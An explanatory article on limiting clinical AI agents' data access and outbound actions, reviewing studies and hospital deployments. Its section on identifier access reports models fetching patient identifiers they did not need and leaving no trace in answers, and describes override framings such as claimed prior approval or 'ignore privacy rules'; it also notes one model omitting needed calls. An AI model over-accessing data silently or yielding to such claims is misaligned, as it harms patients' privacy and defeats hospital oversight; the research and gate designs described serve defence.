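# Limiting what clinical AI agents can do instead of what they can see

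## What does a clinical AI agent read, and what can it do?

A clinical AI agent is a language model that works through a health care task in several steps by calling software tools or operating a screen as a person would. In a short review, *Clinical AI agents*, Ardic (2026) names three features that distinguish agents from older decision support software: they plan towards a goal, use tools, and adapt later steps to earlier results. Ardic treats human oversight as a safeguard that people add when they deploy an agent, since the agent does not supply it.

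An agent needs patient data and some means of acting on it, and either can lead to harm. A hospital can therefore withhold data from the agent, let it read the record but limit what it does next, or do some of both.

### The record and the interface to it

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a care provider keeps patients' histories, results, notes, orders and messages. Some of this information is in coded fields, such as a potassium value or a drug dose. Much of it is free text: visit notes, discharge letters, radiology reports and messages from patients. The facts about one problem are often in several places. Case managers at Sentara Health, a 12-hospital system in Virginia and North Carolina, had to piece together a patient's history from notes, test results and other documents across the EHR, according to TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management*.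 Sentara's AI tool, made by Regard, also uses records from outside the health system. Permission to read "the chart" may therefore include material from clinics that the hospital does not run.

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is the standard format and interface that software uses to read and write health records. It divides a record into typed units called resources. A Patient resource holds a name and date of birth, an Observation holds a laboratory result or a blood pressure, and a ServiceRequest holds an order for a scan or a referral. Software handles resources with the same kinds of request that a web browser uses, ordinarily GET to fetch one, POST to create one and PUT to replace one. Because the types and the requests are separate, a hospital can let a program fetch Observations without letting it create ServiceRequests.

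### How an agent alternates between reading and acting

A language model only produces text. To get a laboratory result, it writes a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. That software returns the result, and the model reads it and decides on the next step.

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the cycle with five parts: the model, a memory, a set of tools, a set of verifiers and the environment the agent works in. In each round, the agent takes in an observation and retrieves relevant information from memory. The model uses both to propose an action. The verifiers check the proposal against the tool's required format and any rules that apply. The software then executes the action, which updates the environment and the memory.

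Suppose an agent is looking into a patient's tiredness. It fetches the latest blood count, reads that haemoglobin is low, looks for a test of iron stores, finds none on file and drafts an order for one. The second search depended on the first result, so it would be hard to list in advance every part of the chart the task will need.

Many hospital systems and insurers' websites have no suitable interface for these tool calls. A computer-use agent works through the screen instead. OpenAI described an early such model as clicking, scrolling or typing until it finishes the task or needs the user, and asking for confirmation before sensitive steps such as entering login details. A computer-use agent can see and click anything available to the logged-in account, and its screenshots may include fields irrelevant to the task. Its actions are also harder to check, because a tool call names the operation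 ("create order"), while a click may specify only a position on the screen.

### Five kinds of operation

The things an agent does in a clinic fall into five kinds.

- Reading: the agent fetches information and changes nothing. Regard's tool at Sentara answers case managers' questions about a patient, with citations that open the underlying entry in the chart.
- Drafting for a person: the agent prepares text or a form that has no effect until someone signs or sends it. In an OpenAI evaluation that Pennic (2026), in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare*, reported, the model GPT-6 Astra read a child's fracture notes and weight logs, then drafted ibuprofen instructions for the caregiver and a separate chart note. It left the instructions unsent and the note unsigned.
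- Changing the record: the agent places an order, corrects an allergy entry or moves an appointment. At Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, call-centre agents cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments, as Becker's Hospital Review reported.
- Sending something to a person or organisation: the agent replies to a patient, refers her to another clinic or submits a form to her insurer.
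- Making a network request: the agent opens a web page, runs a search or calls an outside company's service. Pearl Health, a company that works with independent US practices, noted that computer-use agents can open a real browser, visit any website and submit forms.

An outbound action is anything an agent does that takes effect outside its own session, such as changing the record, sending a message, submitting a form or making a web request. Reading within the EHR and drafting do not count, though two cases are borderline. An unsigned imaging order saved in the EHR is technically a new entry in the record, but FHIR has a "draft" status for such orders, and the radiology department does not act on the order until a clinician signs it. A query to the EHR also crosses a network, but it goes to a system that already holds the data.

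A web search sends the search terms to a company that does not hold the data, which discloses any patient details in them. Xu ranks risk in a common way, with read-only queries at the low end of the scale and irreversible operations, such as writes and payments, at the high end. A web search would count as a read-only query on that scale, but the hospital cannot take back the patient details it disclosed.

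### Data restriction and action restriction

Data restriction limits what the agent can read. A hospital might give the agent only one patient's chart, remove names, or leave out psychiatric notes. In Xu's cycle, this narrows the observations and memory the model works from.

Action restriction limits which outbound actions the agent can take and under what conditions. A hospital might block the agent from every website except one insurer's portal, or hold every order until a clinician signs it. The restriction applies later in the cycle, at the choice of outbound tools and the check before execution.

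The label "read-only" can blur the difference between what an agent can read and what it can do. An agent with read-only access to the EHR cannot write to it, but this restricts the agent's actions in only one system. The same agent may still have a browser or a mail account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* product page advertises computer use across websites, desktop apps and internal tools that have no programming interface.

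For example, a doctor asks a read-only agent whether a patient's two rare conditions affect the choice of drug. The agent types both conditions, the patient's age and her home town into a search engine. It has not changed the record, but the search company now has a description that may well identify her.

A supplier can close that route. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare in January 2026. Robert Purinton, chief AI officer of the Florida-based health system AdventHealth, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why hospitals are betting on ChatGPT for Healthcare* that the product restricted certain applications and connectors and did not connect to the live internet. Cutting the connection limits where data can go, however much chart text staff give the model. It also rules out some work, such as filling in a form on an insurer's portal, because the agent needs access to at least that outside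 website.

### A worked example: from a back pain message to an MRI request

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agents for this sort of work. *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) includes a demonstration that starts with a patient's message and ends with a prior authorisation request for an MRI. Prior authorisation is an insurer's agreement, before a scan or treatment, to cover the cost. OpenAI argues for automating these requests on the grounds that the information the insurer needs may already be in the record, but staff still have to find it and enter it into a separate portal.

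This example follows the same steps, with illustrative clinical details. A patient writes that her back pain has returned and now runs down one leg. The agent reads her message, her visit notes, her physiotherapy records and the report of an earlier X-ray. It drafts a reply to her and an order for an MRI of her lower back. Then it opens the insurer's portal and fills in the authorisation form, including how long she has had symptoms and which treatments she has tried.

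| Step | What the agent reads | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the message | Her message, name and contact details | Nothing |
| Searches the chart | Visit notes, physiotherapy records, earlier imaging | Nothing |
| Drafts the MRI order | The fields of the order form | Nothing until a clinician signs; then the order and the reason for it go to radiology |
| Drafts the reply | Nothing new | Nothing until someone sends it; then the text goes to the patient |
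| Opens the insurer's portal | The portal's pages and the form's questions | Web requests, the clinic's login and her insurance number |
| Fills in and submits the form | The chart again, for dates and treatments | Her diagnosis, symptoms, treatment history and any attached notes |

The right-hand column covers data that goes beyond the provider and its contracted data processors. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, everything in the middle column reaches that supplier. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a contract called a Business Associate Agreement for such processing, and OpenAI (2026) offers one to health care customers.

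Some web forms transmit each entry as the user types it, so an agent told to fill in the form and stop before pressing the submit button may already have sent part of the patient's history to the insurer.

Either kind of restriction leaves a gap here if the hospital uses it alone. If the hospital restricts only data, the agent might see only notes about the patient's back, but it could still enter them in the wrong insurer's portal or send them to the wrong patient. If the hospital restricts only actions, the agent could reach only the correct portal, but it could still attach a full visit note that mentions her depression when the form asked for the dates of her physiotherapy. Using both limits where the agent can send information and what it can send. The drawback is that a narrow view of the chart might leave out something that matters to the order, such as an earlier cancer, which would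 make new back pain more urgent.

### The controls OpenAI describes

OpenAI says that organisations can configure approvals and agent access and can record audit logs. A more detailed list comes from Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision*, which covers the general release of the model rather than the health care product. According to Collab365, OpenAI describes controls over:

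- the websites and desktop apps that the agent may use
- uploads and downloads
- browsing history
- the point at which a person must confirm a consequential action.

Enterprise access was off by default at launch. The health care product already had role-based access, audit logs, a choice of where data is stored and customer-managed encryption keys, as OpenAI described in January.

Most of the Astra controls restrict what the agent can do. In the MRI example, a hospital could approve the EHR and one insurer's portal, forbid uploads, and require a person's confirmation before the agent submits the form. The list of approved apps also restricts what data the agent can see, because it cannot read an app it cannot open. Audit logs don't restrict the agent, but they may help the hospital find out afterwards what it did. These are the supplier's own descriptions of its settings, and they don't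 measure how often a setting stops a harmful action.

Two features of the November release make the hospital's task harder. OpenAI introduced new health care plugins in a companion announcement, *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. Pennic counted more than 20, from companies including Availity, Redox and Stedi. A plugin that queries an outside company's service gives the agent another place to send data. Individual clinicians can also use the agents through ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free for eligible clinicians in the US. A hospital's settings are unlikely to apply to accounts it does not manage.

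### How far deployment has gone

Agents are much further along in administrative work than in clinical work. Intermountain's chief information officer told Becker's Hospital Review that by early 2026 an agent there had sorted over 150,000 IT incident tickets in five months and saved an estimated 20,000 staff hours. Another Intermountain tool checked clinical documentation against insurers' requirements. The figures are Intermountain's own, and sorting IT tickets is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a chart.

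Suppliers claim rapid growth since then. Locatelli (2026), in *Claude computer use in healthcare*, wrote in August that his company, Asteroid, by its own count ran thousands of computer-use agents a week across health care, eight times as many as six months before. OpenAI's November agents are available, but in the trade press Landi (2026), in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*, described the partners' work, which includes referrals and prior authorisations, as testing.

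Hospital executives were cautious about using agents for clinical work in early 2026. Mass General Brigham told Becker's Hospital Review that it had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. Northwestern Medicine's vice president of information services said that high-stakes clinical uses were "still in the first inning". HonorHealth, in Arizona, was using agents for post-discharge follow-up and pre-surgical testing, but had not extended them to other departments.

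Independent reports from the autumn are mostly about tools that read and draft. Geist (2026), in *Outer Cape Health Services clinicians use AI tools in patient care*, interviewed a local reporter about a group of community clinics in Massachusetts. Clinicians there use Abridge, which turns recordings of appointments into notes, and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. Staff who want to use AI for anything else must submit a proposal to the IT and compliance teams, who check it against HIPAA before approving it case by case.

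A trial of Google's experimental system AMIE went further by having the software talk to patients directly. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that 98 people at one Boston primary care practice completed both a written exchange with AMIE and their appointment, and a doctor watched every exchange live. The doctors never had to stop an exchange for safety, but they added clinical clarifications in five. The trial offers little evidence about agents that read a full chart and place orders, because AMIE did not have the complete medical record and its task was to prepare the consultation.

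Ardic found the same gap in the wider literature in November 2026. Most of the evidence came from technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, and relatively little came from prospective evaluation in routine care. OpenAI's own safety ratings of 99 percent over 325 tasks come from simulated inbox work.

Access to records is widening. In September, Broderick (2026) reported that new OpenAI tools would let health care organisations connect ChatGPT with authorised patient records. In October, Diaz (2026) reported that Epic, Sentara's EHR supplier, was exploring AI agents for routine visits to reduce appointment delays.

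## Why would an agent need the real patient record?

In the MRI example, a narrow view of the chart could have hidden an earlier cancer. Supporters of broad access expect losses of this kind to be common and hard to predict. Their argument has four steps:

1. A clinical decision often depends on facts that different people entered in different parts of the record, sometimes years apart.
2. Nobody can list in advance which of those facts a new case will need.
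3. An agent that lacks a fact will guess it, leave it out or ask someone.
4. A wrong guess or an omission can harm the patient, and asking works only if someone is available who knows the answer. Withholding data therefore creates a clinical risk of its own.

Suppose a woman writes to her clinic about a urinary infection, and the agent drafts an order for an antibiotic at the usual dose. Two entries in her record would change that order. Nine years ago, another hospital recorded a severe allergic reaction to the same family of antibiotics. Last month, her creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, was high, which suggests the drug would leave her body slowly and build up. If the agent can see neither entry, the order looks routine. Requiring a clinician to sign every order helps only if the clinician opens the chart and finds what the agent missed.

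A hospital could hide the allergy list and the kidney results from the model and let separate checking software read them. The software might catch this order, but only because allergies and poor kidney function are well-known dangers that somebody has written rules for.

### Who argues for broad access

In *ObGynLongBench*, Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 976 pregnancies at one hospital. By the time a clinician had to make a given decision, the record held on average 479 laboratory tests, 82 vital-sign measurements, 25 notes and 6 ultrasound reports. Clinicians also copy old notes into new ones, as *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) points out, so the same observation may appear many times while a more important one appears once.

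Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When OpenClaw Meets Hospital* that no two patients present identically, so no fixed list of software functions can cover everything clinicians will ask for. The same reasoning applies to a fixed list of data fields. *EHR-MCP* (2025), which describes a system connecting GPT-4.1 to a hospital's records, concludes that an agent should gather information in rounds, as a clinician does.

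*MedBeads* (2026) describes the danger in the third step. A model cannot recover a fact it was never given, but it may still write a coherent answer, and the reader then has trouble telling what came from the record and what the model filled in.

Some of the advocates have a commercial interest. Perera (2026), in *The problem with clinical AI*, argues that a tool with access only to a fifteen-minute visit will miss diagnoses and risks that years of records would reveal. He is co-founder and chief technology officer of Navina, a company that sells AI for using patient data, and part of his argument is that incomplete documentation costs care organisations revenue. He offers no measurements. *When OpenClaw Meets Hospital* has a co-author who works for an internet hospital company.

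A hospital can give an agent broad access to the record and still limit what the agent can do. Yang and colleagues would let an agent search a patient's history over many years, but their design blocks outbound network connections and allows only tools the hospital has audited. The operating system enforces those limits, so they don't depend on the model following its instructions.

### What MIRA had to look up

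MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) is an agent that diagnoses and treats simulated emergency patients. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues tested it on 574 cases from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital (*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, *Nature*, June 2026). The cases covered eight diseases, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer. MIRA ran on GPT-4o, which The Decoder described as already outdated (*AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*).

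At the start of a case MIRA knew only the patient's main symptom. It had 11 tools and had to request almost everything else:

- It took a history by questioning a simulated patient, a second language model that answered from the documented account of the illness.
- It requested the findings of the physical examination.
- It ordered blood and urine tests, choosing each one separately because the researchers left out the usual ready-made panels.
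- It ordered cultures and scans, and the system returned the patient's real results from the first 24 hours in hospital.

MIRA then prescribed drugs, scheduled procedures and admitted the patient. Its diagnosis matched the recorded one in 88.9% of cases, ranging from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia. Physicians worked through 311 of the cases with the same tools and simulated patients. MIRA was right in 87.8% of these, four board-certified physicians in 78.1%, and a group of six with mixed experience in 71.1%. MIRA also requested 51.1% of the blood tests in the original records, compared with 28.3% for the board-certified physicians, and the extra results may explain some of its lead.

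These figures show that an agent can find and use information a step at a time. They do not measure how much access helps, because Ferber and colleagues did not run MIRA on the same cases without some of the data. MIRA had earlier medical history only for pancreatic cancer, where the researchers judged previous scans and biopsies essential to the diagnosis. A referee in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) asked why they had provided the history only for that disease. For the other seven diseases, MIRA worked from the current illness alone and usually reached the right diagnosis. If anything, this suggests that not every decision needs the whole chart.

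The choice of cases also hid the effect of missing data, because the researchers dropped cases that lacked an examination, blood results or the relevant scan. Two physicians then reviewed 600 of the remaining cases and removed 26 because they agreed that the available data could not support a diagnosis. For example, a transferred patient's chest X-ray report might have been on paper at the bedside and never entered into the database. The physicians still accepted the recorded diagnoses in those 26 cases, which is indirect evidence that an agent would need the real patient record.

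In MIRA's safety check, a board-certified physician reviewed the treatment of 56 patients and found no dose unsuited to the patient's kidney function and no drug that conflicted with a recorded allergy. However, the reviewer could rate a case "likely safe" when nothing in the record contradicted the prescription, so a case could also get that rating because information was missing from the record.

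The study offers some support for having agents ask patients questions instead of reading their records. After talking to simulated patients, MIRA listed the drugs they took at home with 95.2% completeness. But these patients answered from written notes, and Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that real patients leave things out and contradict themselves more. An agent that works through an inbox overnight also can't ask patients questions as it works.

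### The same models with more and less of the record

Xiang and colleagues directly tested how the amount of the record a model sees affects its accuracy, using 17 models and 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in pregnancy. Each model answered each question three times, once with only the key facts, once with everything recorded that day, and once with the full history up to that point. The full histories averaged about 31,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The table shows the accuracy of the four commercial models, the model that the full history helped most, and the model it hurt most.

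| Model | Key facts only | Same-day record | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 79.1% | 67.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.4% | 62.3% | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.8% | 61.2% | 64.4% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 75.5% | 58.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.4% | 52.7% | 59.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 64.0% | 48.1% | 41.3% |

Fourteen of the 17 models scored higher with the full history than with the same-day record, so the earlier entries contained useful facts. The gain was small for the commercial models, between 1.3 and 3.2 percentage points. A hospital that limited an agent built on one of these models to the current visit would lose some accuracy, but less than the argument for access might suggest. But the average can hide serious errors, because a missed allergy counts the same in this score as a wrongly timed scan.

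Three models, all built for medicine, did worse with the full history. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to limits on how much text these models can take in at once. That explanation is incomplete, since two other models with similar limits improved.

Every model did best with the key facts alone, scoring 7.6 to 22.7 points higher than with the full history. This is weaker evidence for restricting data than it seems, because a hospital could not copy the arrangement. The researchers picked the facts after matching each case to the clinical rule that decided the answer. A hospital would have to choose what to show the agent before it knew which rule applied.

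The other direct tests are narrower. *IMCBench* (Xenochristou, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon's health AI group, had models advise simulated patients about skin problems. The models normally saw a photograph and a record summarising the patient's conditions, drugs, allergies and test results. Removing the record from four of the models lowered their average safety score by 0.23 on a scale from 1 to 5, and removing the photograph lowered it by 0.18. The records were synthetic, and other language models did the scoring. The scoring rules also penalised models for missing relevant facts in the record, so some of the 0.23 drop may come from the rules.

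*ClinTraceBench* (2026) includes 1,500 questions that test whether models guess. The record did not contain the answers, and the correct response was to say so. With no record, the four models still answered between 32% and 100% of the questions. They answered between 9% and 30% with the full record, and between 1% and 12% with only the last visit. Models without data do guess, which supports the argument, but models with one visit guessed less than those with the full record. About half of the real errors with the full record were invented values that were plausible but had no support in the chart. The test cannot show the drawbacks of the narrow view, because every question was unanswerable and a model that declines too readily is not penalized.

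An agent may also mistake a failed search for a missing fact. In *PatientFlowSynth*, Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) at Oracle, which sells EHR software, had GPT-5.6 Luna check claims against the charts of 225 synthetic patients, such as whether a patient had received a vaccine at her last completed visit. FHIR labels a completed visit "finished", and a search for the status "completed" is invalid. When the researchers told the model about the label, the share of fully correct answers rose from 40.7% to 51.3%. However, on claims for which the chart really held too little evidence, agreement with the reference answer fell from 49.2% to 29.3%. Part of the earlier agreement was luck, because the model had reported insufficient evidence after a failed search, without examining the relevant records, and that happened to be the right answer.

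A filter that silently removes psychiatric notes could mislead an agent in the same way, because an empty result suggests that the patient has no psychiatric history. A hospital can reduce this risk by having the software report when it withholds data, though for some patients that notice itself reveals sensitive information.

### When more of the chart makes answers worse

Giving an agent more data is not always better, according to a group writing in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*. Their own summary, Imperial College London's *Relevance Over Recall*, argues that clinicians constantly revise and discard old information, while many AI systems treat everything in the record as equally meaningful. An old suspicion that nobody confirmed can then return as a diagnosis, and a stigmatising label can keep shaping how staff treat the patient. The group wants systems to give less weight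 to entries that are old, inaccurate or superseded.

This argument concerns how much weight to give entries in the record, and it does not straightforwardly favour withholding them. To know that a diagnosis no longer holds, the agent usually has to read the later entry that overturned it. A filter that excluded everything older than two years would remove many obsolete labels, but it would also remove the allergic reaction from nine years ago.

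Experiments support part of the group's concern. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models read a chest X-ray together with up to five realistic but irrelevant earlier reports. The models performed worse because they did not reliably separate relevant from irrelevant text. The most advanced models were affected least, but every model family had the problem. The added reports concerned other body parts or unrelated findings, so the experiment did not test the effect of an outdated diagnosis.

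Length alone can also be a problem. In the pregnancy study, accuracy fell as the histories grew longer, and the models' explanations drew on less of the relevant evidence. *CliCARE* (2025) reports a similar decline on long cancer records for a small model, Qwen-3-8B, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro performed consistently at every length. Gemini scored best on the longest records, after software had organised the history. A hospital with a strong model therefore has less reason to shorten the chart to improve accuracy, though it may still have reason to do so for privacy.

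An agent with access to the whole record can read little of it. Xiang and colleagues compared several ways of giving models the record, and the best was an agent that first worked out what the decision required and then searched for it. Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on 100 de-identified records. In the first, the agent read short indexes and chose which documents to open; in the second, the software fetched passages worded like the question. Both found about 88% of the relevant material, but 78% of what the first method fetched was relevant, against 35% for the second. On questions that spanned several episodes of care, the first method also found more of the relevant material (85% against 70%). Searching this way reduces how much patient data reaches the model, and nobody has to choose the facts in advance. However, it doesn't restrict the agent's access to data, because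 the agent decides what to open and could open more.

An agent that reads the chart may still fail to use what is in it. At Stanford Health Care, 11 hospital physicians used MedAgentBrief, a system that drafts a summary of a patient's stay, for ten weeks. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the system started from the admission history and the latest note, then revised its draft against the other notes in date order. The physicians gave safety feedback on 100 summaries, flagging omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%. The omissions included plans for stable long-term conditions and doubts about the diagnosis.

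The physicians judged 88% of the summaries to have no potential for harm, and the researchers concluded from the written feedback that the omissions had not changed any immediate decision. MedAgentBrief only emailed drafts, which the physicians used in 57% of discharges, so its errors had no effect unless a physician let them through. This restriction on its actions worked alongside broad access to the notes. But the 25% includes only the omissions that the physicians noticed. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which covers a summary tool used across several hospitals, also identifies missing information as the main problem, and warns that physicians find it harder to detect than invented content. That tool could process only a small amount of text at once, so some of its omissions may have occurred because the model never received the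 necessary notes.

An agent can also retrieve the right facts and misread them. In a case from *PhysicianBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the treatment of a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands made too little hormone because the pituitary gland was not stimulating them. It retrieved her diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, but took one high laboratory value as proof that the adrenal glands themselves were diseased. It then recommended fludrocortisone, which she did not need and which can raise blood pressure and lower potassium. A check on the prescription might have prevented this error, but more data probably would not have, since the model had already retrieved the correct diagnosis.

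## How much of the record can be withheld without harming the agent's work?

Withholding some kinds of data harms the agent's work more than withholding others. A hospital can hide the details that identify a patient, parts of that patient's history, or other patients' records. The MRI request shows how much the harm differs.

| What the hospital hides | Effect on the MRI request |
|---|---|
| Direct identifiers, such as her name, date of birth, address and insurance number | The agent can still work out whether a scan is justified, provided the software gives it her age. It can't complete the insurer's form. |
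| Part of her history, such as everything more than two years old | The agent may miss an earlier cancer, or a course of physiotherapy that the insurer asks about. |
| Other patients' records | None. Everything the request needs is in her own chart. |

An agent may need broad access to a patient's record because important facts, such as an allergic reaction from nine years ago, can be buried in it. That reason doesn't apply to other patients' records, so a hospital can let the agent read twenty years of one patient's notes and block every other chart. Some tasks need more than one chart. A newborn's care may depend on the mother's record, and a search for patients who have missed a test has to cover many people.

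### Do agents fetch identifiers they don't need?

An agent can do much clinical work without knowing the patient's identity, but it may look it up anyway. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers created 100 synthetic patient records and gave each of five models three tools. One returned clinical information and another returned laboratory results, both without identifiers or dates. The third returned ten identifiers, including name, address, Social Security number and insurance number. Each identifier was a "canary", an invented value that the researchers could search for in the model's answer.

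Five of the models' nine tasks needed no identifiers: assessing blood sugar control, staging kidney disease, adjusting diabetes drugs, estimating cardiovascular risk and checking for drug interactions. The other four were requests for an identifier, such as a medical record number or proof of insurance membership.

The researchers also varied the policy in the model's instructions, using four levels:

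- an instruction to gather everything available with every tool, as a worst case
- no policy, although the identifier tool's own description still said that it was restricted
- an instruction to access identifiers only when strictly necessary
- an institutional policy based on minimum necessary, the HIPAA standard that limits many uses of patient data to what the purpose requires.

They framed the requests in seven ways. One was a plain request, and in the others the user claimed to be a senior medical auditor, demanded the answer in FHIR format, cited an emergency, told the model to ignore privacy rules, told it to fetch the full chart first, or claimed that someone had already approved every tool call. They tested three of the models with five sets of wording and the other two with one, for a total of 374,000 trials.

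The table gives results for the five tasks that needed no identifiers. The researchers call a trial "silent access" when the model fetched identifiers but included none of them in its final answer. The first two columns of figures combine every policy level except the worst case.

| Model | Fetched identifiers | Silent access | Silent access under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
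| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A hospital that checked only the agent's answers would miss many unneeded fetches. Under the strictest policy, between 48% and 93% of the unneeded fetches by the first three models left no identifier in the answer.

With these three models, a written policy worked well for ordinary requests but much less well when a user claimed an exemption. Outside the worst case, the models fetched unneeded identifiers in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials after a plain request, and in 43% to 76% when the user claimed that the calls already had approval. Under the strictest policy, silent access occurred only when requests tried to override the policy or claimed approval.

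Claude Opus 4.8 never fetched an identifier it didn't need, but under the instruction to access identifiers only when strictly necessary, it omitted 15.4% of the calls that the identifier tasks required. In the MRI example, an agent that did this would leave the insurance number blank on some forms. Staff would probably notice and fill it in, but doing so would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save. The ranking of models is tentative because Lee and colleagues ran Opus and GPT-5.5 only once each and did not match the models' settings.

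Fetching identifiers brought no clear benefit. GPT-5.4 scored the answers on a four-point scale, and each of the first three models averaged 0.002 to 0.137 points lower when it had fetched identifiers. The data ruled out an improvement of more than about 0.15 points. DeepSeek's answers scored 0.86 points higher with identifiers when the user claimed approval, but a quarter of its answers without them contained only an unfinished tool call. These comparisons are rough because a second model agreed only moderately with the scores and the researchers did not randomly assign which trials included identifiers.

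The study supports withholding identifiers, but it does not show that clinical content can be withheld, because the models could always get the clinical information and test results. It also did not test prompt injection, in which text placed in material the agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. The missing dates made the tasks simpler than real work, where an insurer may ask, for example, when a patient's physiotherapy began.

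### A gate before the agent reads

A hospital can enforce the policy with a pre-execution gate, a check that allows or refuses a tool call before it runs. Lee and colleagues tested three gates on 5,188 calls to the identifier tool that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy. The tasks required 3,832 of these calls but not the other 1,356. None of the gates received the identifiers.

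| Who or what decided | Unneeded calls allowed | Needed calls refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, judging its own calls | 0.885% | 1.253% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.574% |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

Without a gate, silent access occurred in 3.72% of the trials that needed no identifiers. DeepSeek's self-check cut this to about 0.02%, and the other two gates cut it to zero. But these are best-case results, because the gates used the same criterion that the researchers used to label the tasks. The fixed rule applied those labels directly, so it could not err. The researchers also did not test what an agent does after a refusal, such as trying again or looking for the same data elsewhere.

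The fixed rule is still a practical option. When a hospital starts an agent to complete an authorisation form, the task type is already set in the hospital's software, which can make the identifier tool available at the step that needs it. A model is needed to judge the request only when the purpose has to be worked out from free text. This adds a model call and may mean that another company handles the data.

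Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes a gate that would cover everything an agent retrieves. Tallam, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, separates one decision point from the four systems that enforce its decisions: the network, the identity system, the machine running the agent and the data store. For the MRI request, the process would run as follows:

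1. The agent proposes a search of the chart for notes about back pain.
2. The decision point considers who delegated the task, the agent's plan, and what the agent has already read and done in the session. The agent can never have more authority than the nurse or doctor it works for.
3. The decision point allows the search, refuses it, narrows it, rewrites it or refers it to a person.
4. The data store limits the search to the permitted records. Here that could mean everything in this patient's chart and nothing in anyone else's.
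5. The search runs, and the model receives only the results.
6. The software records the decision and whether each system enforced it. If a system whose approval the action depends on cannot enforce the decision, the action does not go ahead.

Step 4 addresses a common fault in the connectors that link agents to other software. They tend to grant broad access, such as a whole mailbox when the task concerns one conversation. Tallam argues that filtering the agent's output after it has read the mailbox is too late, because what it has read can shape its later decisions and the filter cannot detect the plan behind the text.

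Whether a hospital can limit the agent's actions instead of its access depends on the harm it wants to prevent. If it is worried about patient details leaving its systems, it can block the outgoing message after the agent has read them. But to keep unneeded details from reaching the agent or the model's supplier, it has to stop the retrieval. The silent-access results support this second concern, because an answer often contains no sign of what the agent fetched.

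There is little evidence for the full design. Tallam measured the speed and correctness of the decision software, which takes a few microseconds, but did not test it with a working agent. A gate also needs a basis for its decisions. It can usually determine from the task which patient is involved and whether an identifier is necessary, but not which old notes matter.

### Taking identifiers out of free text

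Keeping identifiers behind one tool was easy because the records were synthetic and structured. In a real chart, names and telephone numbers also appear in visit notes, so a hospital that wanted to hide them would need software to remove them from the text, a process called de-identification. Losing identifiers need not harm clinical reasoning, since MIRA made its diagnoses from de-identified records. But the software may also remove or alter clinical facts. For example, a program that looks for surnames might delete "Parkinson" from a diagnosis.

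Researchers have rarely measured how much clinical information is lost in de-identification. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a review of de-identification with language models, found only one earlier study that had checked how well clinical concepts survived. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) compared several types of software and found that almost all preserved clinical information well. The exception was Presidio, an open-source tool, which scored about 0.10 lower than the rest. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether an agent would make the same decision from the de-identified text as from the original.

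De-identification software also misses identifying details. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports a test of eight language models and two purpose-built systems on 100 notes about children with cancer, in which experts had marked 5,322 such details. All the systems missed identifiers specific to the institution, which might include an in-house name for a clinic. Listing the missed categories in a model's instructions recovered most of these identifiers. The researchers also found real identifiers that the experts had overlooked, so a good score against expert markings doesn't guarantee that the text is clean. Even perfectly cleaned notes may describe someone recognisable, such as a patient with two rare conditions and a known home town.

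For the MRI request, de-identified notes would be enough to draft the order but not to complete the insurer's form. The hospital could give the model placeholders and have ordinary software insert the real name and insurance number. Tallam describes a related step in which the gate replaces a sensitive identifier in a tool call with a token. Placeholders work less well for a computer-use agent than for tool calls with named fields, because the agent's next screenshot of the portal would show the real values.

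### Limiting how many patients an agent can open

An agent that reads one patient's full chart may not need access to any other patient's. Tallam's examples include a rule that bars an agent from retrieving a second customer's records in the same session. The network can also limit how often an agent calls a service. In a hospital, these rules would mean one patient per session and a maximum number of charts per hour. The maximum would have to apply across sessions, since an agent could otherwise read every chart in the hospital by starting a new session for each patient.

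With such limits, a faulty or hijacked agent could expose a few charts instead of thousands, and the agent could still read the full history of the patient it was working on. The limits don't stop the agent from sending that history elsewhere, so the hospital would also need to restrict the agent's outbound actions.

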